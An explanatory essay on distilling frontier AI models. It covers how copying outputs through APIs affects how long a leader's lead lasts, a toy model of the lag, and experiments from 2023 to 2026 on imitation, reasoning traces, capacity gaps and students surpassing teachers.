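# Distillation from frontier AI models and how long a lead can last

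## Why copying might keep rivals close behind but not ahead

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models because a small student costs less to run than a large teacher. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distills from its larger Gemini models and sells as the quick, cheap option.

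A company can distill a model that belongs to another company. Developers sell access to their best models through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model, and customers can use the replies as training examples. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have all accused Chinese developers of using replies this way to build competing models, in breach of their terms of service. US firms and agencies call the practice "illicit", "adversarial" or "malicious" distillation. A more neutral term is "unauthorized distillation", meaning distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, counts distillation as authorized when it happens inside one company or under the permissive license of an open model.

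Distillation affects the balance of power in AI because it affects how long a lead lasts. At any time, one developer (the leader) has the most capable model, and others (the followers) are trying to match it. If followers can copy the leader's model cheaply, they should never fall far behind. But they can copy only what the leader has already built, so copying alone should never put them ahead.

### What the student trains on

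The term "distillation" comes from three Google researchers who, following earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, wanted to compress large neural networks into small ones. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) note that an image classifier produces a probability for every possible label, including the wrong ones. When shown a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Those ratios contain information about how the network generalizes that the correct label alone does not. So they trained the small network to match all of the large network's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

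One obstacle was that a good classifier is nearly certain of its answer, which leaves the interesting probabilities too close to zero to influence training. Their remedy was a setting called temperature, $T$, in the formula that turns the network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary formula. A higher $T$ flattens the list, making the small probabilities large enough to matter. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then returns to $T = 1$ for use.

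On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities that the large one assigned to each digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

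At each step, a language model also assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A rival would need all of these probabilities to copy the model the way Hinton and colleagues did, but API customers normally get only text. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in his February 2026 Interconnects essay, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that this rules out the original technique for anyone working through an API. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj finds no evidence that rivals are obtaining token-level probabilities.

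Text is still enough to train on. The rival assembles prompts, such as coding tasks or mathematics problems, and sends them to the teacher. It stores the replies, if possible with the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. It throws out the bad ones. Then it uses supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of its own model to reproduce a set of example answers. For a prompt $x$ and a reply made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the student's probabilities $q$ so as to make this sum small:

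$$-\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Each reply is a random draw from the teacher's own probabilities, so a student trained on enough unfiltered replies moves toward the distribution that soft targets would have shown it directly. The rival needs more replies than it would if it could see the teacher's lists of probabilities.

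The volume of data is manageable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a set of small student models on 800,000 examples of output from its own reasoning model, R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts that at about 4 billion tokens. It also says the students had access to R1's probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes plain fine-tuning on R1's text, which fits better with a training set of written examples. The difference matters because students trained on text are a fair guide to what an API customer could do.

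Other forms of distillation are less open to outsiders. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. This requires the teacher's token probabilities, so developers use it with their own models or with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hugging Face reports that several laboratories now train separate specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for code, and use this method to merge them into a single student. But an API customer can pay to have the teacher grade a student's answers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that this yields much, because such graders are noisy and the strongest models cost too much to use in bulk.

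### The argument and its premises

The argument that copying keeps followers close, but behind, rests on five premises:

1. Leading developers sell their models' outputs.
2. Those outputs carry capability.
3. Copying a capability costs far less than discovering it.
4. The teacher's level caps the copy.
5. Followers can get outputs at scale despite countermeasures.

Apart from the cap, the premises imply that a follower can afford to collect and learn from whatever a leader sells. Each new capability should then appear in a rival's model as soon as the rival has had time to gather data and train. This sets an upper bound on the time lag, the number of months after the leader that a follower reaches the same level. The cap sets the lower bound, because a copier that can't surpass its teacher has to wait for each release, then collect data and train on it, while the leader moves on.

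If both bounds hold, it is hard for one developer to dominate by getting far ahead, and just as hard for a follower to take the lead by copying. Anthropic thinks the stakes are high and the upper bound can be broken. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes Chinese laboratories' ability to stay close to talent, loopholes in chip export controls, and distillation. It estimates that cutting off access to the chips and stopping distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from those policies, so the estimate is best read with that interest in mind.

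The premise that leaders sell outputs looks safe as a description of the business. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) notes that companies are Anthropic's biggest customers, and Interconnects doubts that any leading laboratory would risk giving up its API. The premise is less safe for the very best models. Epoch AI observes that leaders could keep those for themselves or for chosen customers, and Anthropic did roughly that in April 2026, when it opened Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Access bans and withheld models test the premises in practice.

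The digit experiment settles whether outputs carry capability only for small classifiers and full probabilities. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy an entire model, since it produces training data, which is one input to a long process. Interconnects calls the benefits "very jagged". They are large where the follower has no training pipeline of its own for a skill, but outputs from a given teacher can also unexpectedly make a student worse. Researchers measured how much capability passes through text in imitation experiments in 2023 and 2025. The charge that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs raises the same question about a commercially important model.

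The best-known estimate of how much compute (the amount of computation used to train, test or run models) followers save comes from a closed-door meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors on January 26, 2025, days after R1 came out. In the notes as translated in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, participants describe AI progress as a step function on which followers need about ten times less compute. The same notes, as translated by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*, explain that explorers have to go through trial and error, while a follower knows the goal from the first day. That is plausible, but it applies to following in general. Followers also learn from published papers and from hiring, and they save effort because they know that something can be done. The tenfold figure therefore doesn't show how much compute distillation alone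 saves, which needs a separate estimate.

The premise most open to dispute is that copying cannot take a rival past the original. The White House made a similar claim in an April 2026 memo, quoted by Defense One (2026), saying that models built by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Participants at the Chinese meeting thought that distillation makes a model's answers less varied and so lowers the limit on how capable it can become, and that nobody could surpass OpenAI by distillation alone. Epoch AI divides the ways of keeping up into original innovation, replicating others' methods and training on others' outputs, and says that only original innovation offers a chance of overtaking.

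In Interconnects, Lambert objects with an example from inside Anthropic. Claude Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of that to good internal distillation from Opus. A student can therefore surpass a model that taught it, but Sonnet's developers were also adding their own work. This leaves a weaker premise, that copying alone adds nothing beyond the teacher and a follower who passes the leader must have supplied the difference. The argument also requires that followers supply that difference more slowly than leaders improve, which is much less obvious. Epoch AI grants that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. Laboratory experiments in which students beat their teachers also bear on the argument, as does the comparison between Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released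 in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Interconnects considers it almost impossible to block distillation completely, and thinks getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. Toner adds that restrictions would also affect legitimate customers, which limits how strict providers can be. The campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported in 2026 show what determined rivals managed to collect. Providers have since tried hiding or altering what their models reveal, as well as using contract terms and bans. How well these measures work will determine how long rivals keep their access.

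### A toy model of the lag

Some arithmetic shows what the two bounds amount to. The model below is an illustration, with round numbers.

Suppose that the leader's best model gains $g$ points a month on some index of capability. The leader holds each model for $r$ months before selling access. The follower then needs $d$ months to collect outputs and train, and the copy comes out $\delta$ points below its teacher. Today's copy thus descends from a model that the leader finished $r + d$ months ago, when the leader stood $g(r+d)$ points lower than now. Adding the copying loss gives the capability gap, the difference between leader and follower at one moment:

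$$G = g(r + d) + \delta$$

The leader covers $g$ points a month, so dividing by $g$ converts the gap into the time lag:

$$L = r + d + \frac{\delta}{g}$$

| Case | $g$ | $r$ | $d$ | $\delta$ | Time lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 months | 9 points |
| Leader improves twice as fast | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 months | 15 points |
| Leader withholds models for six months | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 11 months | 16.5 points |
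| Copying loses nothing | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 months | 6 points |

The starting values are partly based on published figures. The natural index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, which computes it, reports that the index's leading edge has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) puts Anthropic's pace at about 18 points a year, or 1.5 a month, without Mythos Preview, and at 25 a year with an estimated score for that model. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it, so one month is a slightly low figure for $r$. Epoch AI assumes three months for a follower's training run, also for illustration, and the copying loss of three points is a guess.

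In the second row, the leader speeds up and the lag gets shorter, because three lost points now amount to one month of progress instead of two. But the capability gap still grows, from 9 points to 15. If $g$ kept rising, the lag would approach $r + d$, or four months, while the gap would grow without limit. Someone who tracks only the lag could therefore conclude that a follower is catching up when it is falling further behind in capability.

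The change is even easier to miss while it is under way. If the leader doubles its pace today, the follower will still be copying models from before the change for the next four months, so the lag will stay at six months. The gap will widen throughout that period, reaching 15 points by the end. The lag will shrink to five months only afterwards.

Fifteen points is a lot on Epoch AI's scale. It is nearly the difference between o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. A doubling of $g$ is also plausible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

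Another problem with public comparisons is that outsiders can test only the models a leader has released. In the starting case, they would measure a lag of five months and a gap of 7.5 points, because they would miss the month that the leader's newest model spends in-house. The longer leaders withhold models, the more these comparisons understate the lead. Withholding models may also raise $g$. Epoch AI notes that leading developers can run more of the best models to speed up their own research, and expects the effect to become large within a few years. If leaders withheld models for six months and progress were 3 points a month, the formula would give a lag of ten months and a gap of 30 points.

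Even if copying keeps rivals close behind, that gives only partial comfort to anyone worried about one developer's dominance. What a leader could do with its advantage depends on both the size of the gap and how quickly it can act. Anthropic believes a state could field a new military or hacking capability within weeks, so a rival six months behind might catch up too late.

More elaborate models define lag the same way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to slow AI development, measures calendar lag as the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and diffusion from the leader. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader, so the model includes the weaker form of the cap, in which a follower can pass the leader but then has nobody to copy.

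### What the follower has to bring

The toy model treats $d$ and $\delta$ as constants, whatever the follower's own resources. It therefore makes the strong assumption that every follower has the compute and the base model to absorb what it copies. (A base model has been trained only to predict text, not yet to answer, reason or use tools.) Anthropic says laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, and Epoch AI points out that capabilities become harder to transfer as the student model gets smaller.

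Much work also remains after the copying. Lambert describes the copied text as an early step in a long process, used to seed reasoning behavior. The developer must then generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks itself and is rewarded for success. For a follower short of compute, this work would mean a longer $d$, or a larger $\delta$ with each generation of teachers. If $\delta$ grew by half a point a month while the leader gained 1.5 points, the lag would lengthen by four months every year and would no longer have an upper bound.

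The assumption is also doubtful because a follower with a strong base model and good reinforcement learning may hardly need a teacher. Beren, who distills models at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied data mostly provides a convenient starting point and that the major improvements come from the follower's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed early on that it could train a reasoning model without any such starting data, though less efficiently. Beren expects that cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. Toner is more cautious but also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

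A short lag is therefore weak evidence that distillation keeps rivals close, since rivals with enough talent and compute could stay a few months behind without copying anything. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when a leader shuts off its outputs. The lag should then start to grow if distillation keeps followers close, but barely change if Beren is right.

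## What imitation transferred in 2023 and in 2025

In 2023, student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but almost none of its ability. Less than two years later, in January 2025, students trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 came close to R1 itself in competition mathematics. Much of the difference seems to come from the students' base models, which by 2025 already had much of the ability that the copied text brought out.

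### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, on text from OpenAI's models. The resulting chatbots, such as Vicuna and Stanford's Alpaca, seemed very similar to ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers rated it at 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage.

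Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Seven of the eight researchers had built Koala, another model of this kind. The team didn't need to send OpenAI any requests because they gathered ChatGPT conversations that were already public: about 50,000 from a website where users share them, 27,000 answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this text.

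The results looked impressive at first. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The same students' benchmark scores for general knowledge, coding and factual recall stayed flat or fell, and more imitation data didn't help. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The larger LLaMA model's score dropped from 20 to 15 after training, and the smaller one's dropped from 17 to 10.

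The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT does when it answers the same prompt twice. The share of answers that GPT-4 graded as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning method using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong, which raters without expert knowledge could easily miss.

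Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these alone raised the larger LLaMA's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Some of the gain may come from answer format, since the benchmark credits only exact matches and the new data taught the model to answer in a few words. For the same reason, some of the loss after broad training may come from chattier answers. The researchers themselves suspected a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

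Gudibande and colleagues said the overall pattern arose because a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, on roughly a thousand times more text than they had collected from ChatGPT. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use the knowledge it already has. Moving to a larger base model improved scores far more than adding imitation data did, so they advised open developers to build better base models instead of copying. They expected that a company with a large lead in base models could defend it, but noted that if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily mimic the other's model.

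### R1 as a teacher

DeepSeek taught R1 to reason mostly through reinforcement learning and released it with six student models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the students' training set of 800,000 examples. About 600,000 are reasoning problems, nearly all in mathematics and code, and the rest cover writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks. DeepSeek put the cost of generating the data at about $10,000. To make the students, it fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on this set for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning.

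The table below gives the students' scores in percent. AIME is an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, with 30 problems in the 2024 set. MATH-500 consists of competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The table also includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models without long reasoning traces, for comparison.

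| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
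| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both mathematics tests but scored far below them on GPQA, the science test. Evidently a tiny model could learn to work through mathematics problems but was too small to store the knowledge that GPQA requires. Epoch AI similarly notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

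All six students trained on the same examples, so the differences in their scores mostly reflect the models they started from. Size explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student did better on AIME than the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, which started from a version specialized in mathematics, also beat the slightly larger Llama student.

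Comparing the 32-billion-parameter student with the final R1 overstates the copying loss in mathematics. The reasoning examples came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, apparently the one that scored 74.0% on AIME and 70.7% on GPQA. The student scored 1.4 points lower than that checkpoint on AIME and 8.6 points lower on GPQA. The copying loss $\delta$ in the toy model can therefore be close to zero for one skill and large for another in the same student.

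### Copying compared with trial and error

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the same base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 attempts per step, the model made over five million attempts.

The model trained without distillation still scored well below the distilled version on three of the four benchmarks: 47.0% against 72.6% on AIME, 55.0% against 62.1% on GPQA, and 40.2% against 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. The two were close only on MATH-500, at 91.6% and 94.3%. Poor training does not explain the gap, since the model trained without distillation roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size.

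A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model already finds occasionally. A weak model finds few, but a teacher can supply them. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

Copying can therefore be both cheaper and better than discovery for a follower with a modest base model. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for a follower with a large one. DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone. That supports Beren's view that strong developers can manage without a teacher, and it suggests that copying most helps the developers who are furthest from overtaking anyone. Guo and colleagues similarly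 call distillation economical and effective but think that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also expect that reinforcement learning would have substantially improved the student models, so a copier could do better than the scores in the table.

### What had changed since 2023

The base models had improved greatly by 2025. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. The 2023 student models were built on the generation before Llama 2.

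ChatGPT's answers gave a conclusion and perhaps a short explanation, whereas R1's traces include the intermediate steps, with checks, mistakes and changes of direction. A student that learns to write such traces also does more computation before it answers. The average mathematics example in DeepSeek's set is 6,094 tokens long. Gudibande and colleagues had cut their conversations into blocks of 2,048 tokens, so a typical R1 trace would not have fit into one.

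DeepSeek also sampled several replies to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked them with fixed rules or with another model that compared each reply with a known answer. It then removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The ChatGPT conversations of 2023 contained whatever users had chosen to post, whether or not the replies were correct.

Two further differences make the contrast less dramatic. DeepSeek's training set had nearly 29 times as many tokens as the largest in the 2023 study, and three quarters of its examples were mathematics and code, which most of the tests also covered. In that respect, the R1 students' training resembled the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023. Because so much differed between the two experiments, they can't show by themselves which differences mattered. Experiments with very small training sets help to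 separate their effects.

### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did roughly what a rival with an API account would do. They sent 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which at the time returned its reasoning traces, and collected the replies. They discarded every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

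The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers kept it from ending its reasoning too soon, by blocking the marker that closes the trace and adding the word "Wait". The teacher solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples instead gave no substantial further gain. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered AIME scores by about 30 percentage points on average.

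Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 817 examples filtered from tens of millions of problems. It scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier fine-tuned models had scored 6.5% and 59.2% with about a hundred times as much data. Some of the 817 solutions were official ones for contest problems, so this is a test of small, careful datasets more than of distillation.

Muennighoff and colleagues also list other 32-billion students, which makes it possible to compare teachers and amounts of data:

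| Student | Teacher | Teacher's AIME score | Examples | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning data added) | none | | 0 | 26.7 |
| s1, without "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 17,000 | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 79.8 | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student | R1 | 79.8 | 800,000 | 72.6 |

The developers tested these models in different ways, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little, but the larger ones are informative. The first thousand examples raised the score by 23 points. Going from 17,000 to 800,000 examples from R1 added only nine points. When two students each trained on 17,000 examples, the one with the stronger teacher scored 20 points higher.

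Checking answers seems to matter less than one would expect. Only 53.6% of the traces in the s1 dataset were correct by the researchers' own grading. They kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted to convey a way of reasoning more than right answers. Checking may still be worthwhile in a large dataset, but it can't explain the difference between 2023 and 2025. That leaves the reasoning traces and the stronger base models as the main explanations.

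A thousand worked problems contain very little mathematics compared with the trillions of tokens a base model has seen. Ye and colleagues therefore argue that such examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They argue that the number of examples needed depends on how complete that knowledge is and how well the examples demonstrate its use, and much less on the difficulty of the task.

This is close to what Gudibande and colleagues had said about fine-tuning in 2023, so the two sets of results agree better than their headlines suggest. Qwen had a great deal of mathematical ability to draw out, whereas LLaMA had little. An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* also indicates that some of Qwen's ability was there without any teacher. DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so its pretraining text could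 not have included such a model's traces. Reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's standard fine-tuned version.

The explanation has not had a hard test, though. AIME requires only school mathematics, so it is an easy case for drawing out what a model already knows. Good results there don't show whether a thousand traces could teach, say, a specialized engineering skill that was rare in the pretraining data. The GPQA scores suggest they couldn't. Muennighoff and colleagues also leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's 800,000.

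If the explanation is broadly right, a follower with a strong base model can quickly learn a new way of reasoning once a leader sells outputs that demonstrate it. The follower also needs little data. Collecting the whole s1 pool took 59,029 requests, so a provider that watches only for enormous traffic might never notice such a customer. But where a leader's advantage comes from a better base model, a follower can copy much less of it from the outputs.

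### Long reasoning, poorly rationed

A student model can score well and still reach its answers differently from its teacher. R1 adjusts its effort to the problem, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on simpler competition mathematics questions and more than 18,000 on the hardest. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether its six student models do the same. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about a man who copies the way people walk in another city and forgets how to walk himself.

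The models answered arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems for which earlier researchers had recorded how long people take to answer. The length of R1's reasoning traces had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with only 0.34 for the students. The students wrote at length, but the length of their traces matched a problem's difficulty much less closely.

Comparable models without the distillation reached 0.53, and Hu and colleagues conclude that copying overwrote good habits that the students once had. But five of the six students never had those habits, because DeepSeek trained them from raw base models, whereas the "before" versions in the comparison were Qwen and Llama models with ordinary instruction training. The contrast between students and teacher doesn't depend on the choice of "before" versions and is more convincing, although it rests on six students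 of a single teacher.

The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models, but they got more answers right, 90.0% on average against 85.7%. The difference was large on syllogisms (96.4% against 83.9%) and small on common-sense judgments about causes (67.1% against 64.8%).

Hu and colleagues blame the training method. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token in a trace equal weight, whether it is a decisive step or filler. Reinforcement learning had rewarded R1 only when a trace led to the right answer, which encouraged effort where it helped. If they are right, a round of reinforcement learning after distillation, which DeepSeek left out, should repair much of the damage. Choosing shorter examples may also help. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained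 on its own shortest correct answers. It used fewer tokens on easy problems than two distilled models of the same size and scored higher than both on every test except AIME, where one of them was slightly ahead.

### When a better teacher is a worse one

Some studies from 2025 found that small student models learned more from a weaker teacher model, or from one that reasons briefly, than from the best model available. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A large gap would weaken the argument that copying keeps followers close to the leader, because each advance by the leader would make its outputs less useful to anyone training a small model.

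Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran one of these experiments with the original code and data. They also compared each student's performance before and after distillation, which the earlier work had not done. In most cases the student had performed better before distillation, so the original experiment had mostly measured which teacher lowered performance less.

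They found two more flaws in the earlier work. The earlier researchers had kept only examples that both teachers solved, which took away the stronger teacher's advantage on hard problems. They had also included students larger than their teachers, which makes little sense for anyone who distills to save money.

The choice of problems may explain why distillation hurt here when it had worked so well for s1. The rerun used the training problems of the MATH benchmark, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already solves 84% of the MATH-500 test. For s1, the researchers had removed every problem that model could solve. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open, but they found less damage in student models that training had changed less.

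They then ran a fairer test on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were well ahead of the students. They compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, and a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. In 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped in the first comparison, the smaller teacher was better for the smallest students but lost that advantage as students grew. The briefer teacher showed the same pattern in 2 of 10 such tasks.

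Even the eight cases are weak evidence, since they come from single training runs with small test sets. When the researchers repeated four representative tasks with different random seeds, no stable capacity gap appeared. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mostly because it could solve more problems and less because it explained them better. A follower would therefore usually do well to copy the best of its rivals' models, after first checking whether copying helps at all.

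A correct reasoning trace can also contain a step that a particular student model can't follow. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and having them finish it. On the same 1,000 solutions, a Qwen student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%.

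Most of the improvement came from solutions that the smallest student struggled to continue. Its success rate on those was 48%, compared with 85% for the 4-billion-parameter student. The selection exaggerates this rise somewhat, because solutions chosen for one model's failures tend to look easier for any other model. Still, the overall trend suggests that unusable traces are mainly a problem for very small students. Serious followers train models hundreds of times larger, although they also copy much harder material.

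The same study offers some evidence on how much API customers lose by seeing only text. Li and colleagues trained each student to match the full token probabilities of the next larger Qwen model. This raised scores on olympiad problems by 4.3 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter student and 2.6 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, but did not improve the 4-billion-parameter student's score. Access to probabilities may matter less for larger students. The evidence is thin, however, because each teacher was only about two or three times the size of its student and the training problems were elementary.

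### Habits that pass to agents

Leading models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by searching files, editing code and running tests. A student model learns to copy an agent by training on records of these actions as well as on text. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by the sequences of actions they took on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model trained on the work of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

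The student worked much as its teacher did. Oderinwale measured the distance between two agents' patterns of action on a scale where zero means identical. Teacher and student were 0.25 apart, about half the distance between other pairs. Models from the same family but different generations were 0.52 apart on average. The most distinctive habit of both teacher and student was to create a new file and immediately run a test. Agents differ so consistently that a classifier could identify which one had produced an unfamiliar record 85.7% of the time. These patterns might one day be evidence of unauthorized distillation, but a single teacher and student are too few to show how reliable that evidence would be.

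The student imitated Claude's tool use about as closely when it failed as when it succeeded. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. Oderinwale suggests that closer imitation could make students more successful, but this small difference makes a student's resemblance to its teacher a poor guide to how much of the teacher's ability it has acquired, much as it was with ChatGPT's imitators in 2023.

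## Experiments in which students beat their teachers

Student models have outperformed their teachers in many experiments, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit its student's. The margins were largest when the student learned from many weak teachers that made different mistakes, or when the developer added something to the copied answers, such as a way to check them. A student that only imitates one strong teacher usually matches it or does worse.

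### Averaging out errors

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts of human chess games. The models learned to predict the next character and never saw the rules or a board. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The researchers rated the models by having them play hundreds of games against the chess program Stockfish.

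The chess models trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a sampling temperature close to zero. At temperature 1, a model chooses each move about as often as the human players did, so it repeats their blunders. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common move. Weak players blunder in many different ways, so the most common move is often a good one.

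The mathematics shows why temperature matters. With enough data, the student's probabilities $\hat f$ for each answer $y$ to a question $x$ become the average of its $k$ teachers' probabilities:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A student that samples from this average at temperature 1 gets the average of its teachers' scores, so it can't beat the best teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can beat the best teacher at a low temperature if its most likely answers score higher than that teacher does. Their proof assumes that every teacher answers the same mix of questions.

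Suppose that three teachers each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and make their errors independently. A student that gives the majority answer is right when all three teachers are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The student scores 78.4%, better than any of its teachers. But if all three teachers fail on the same 30% of questions, the majority is wrong on all of them and the student scores 70%. If the teachers give identical answers on half the questions and err independently on the other half, the student scores 74.2%.

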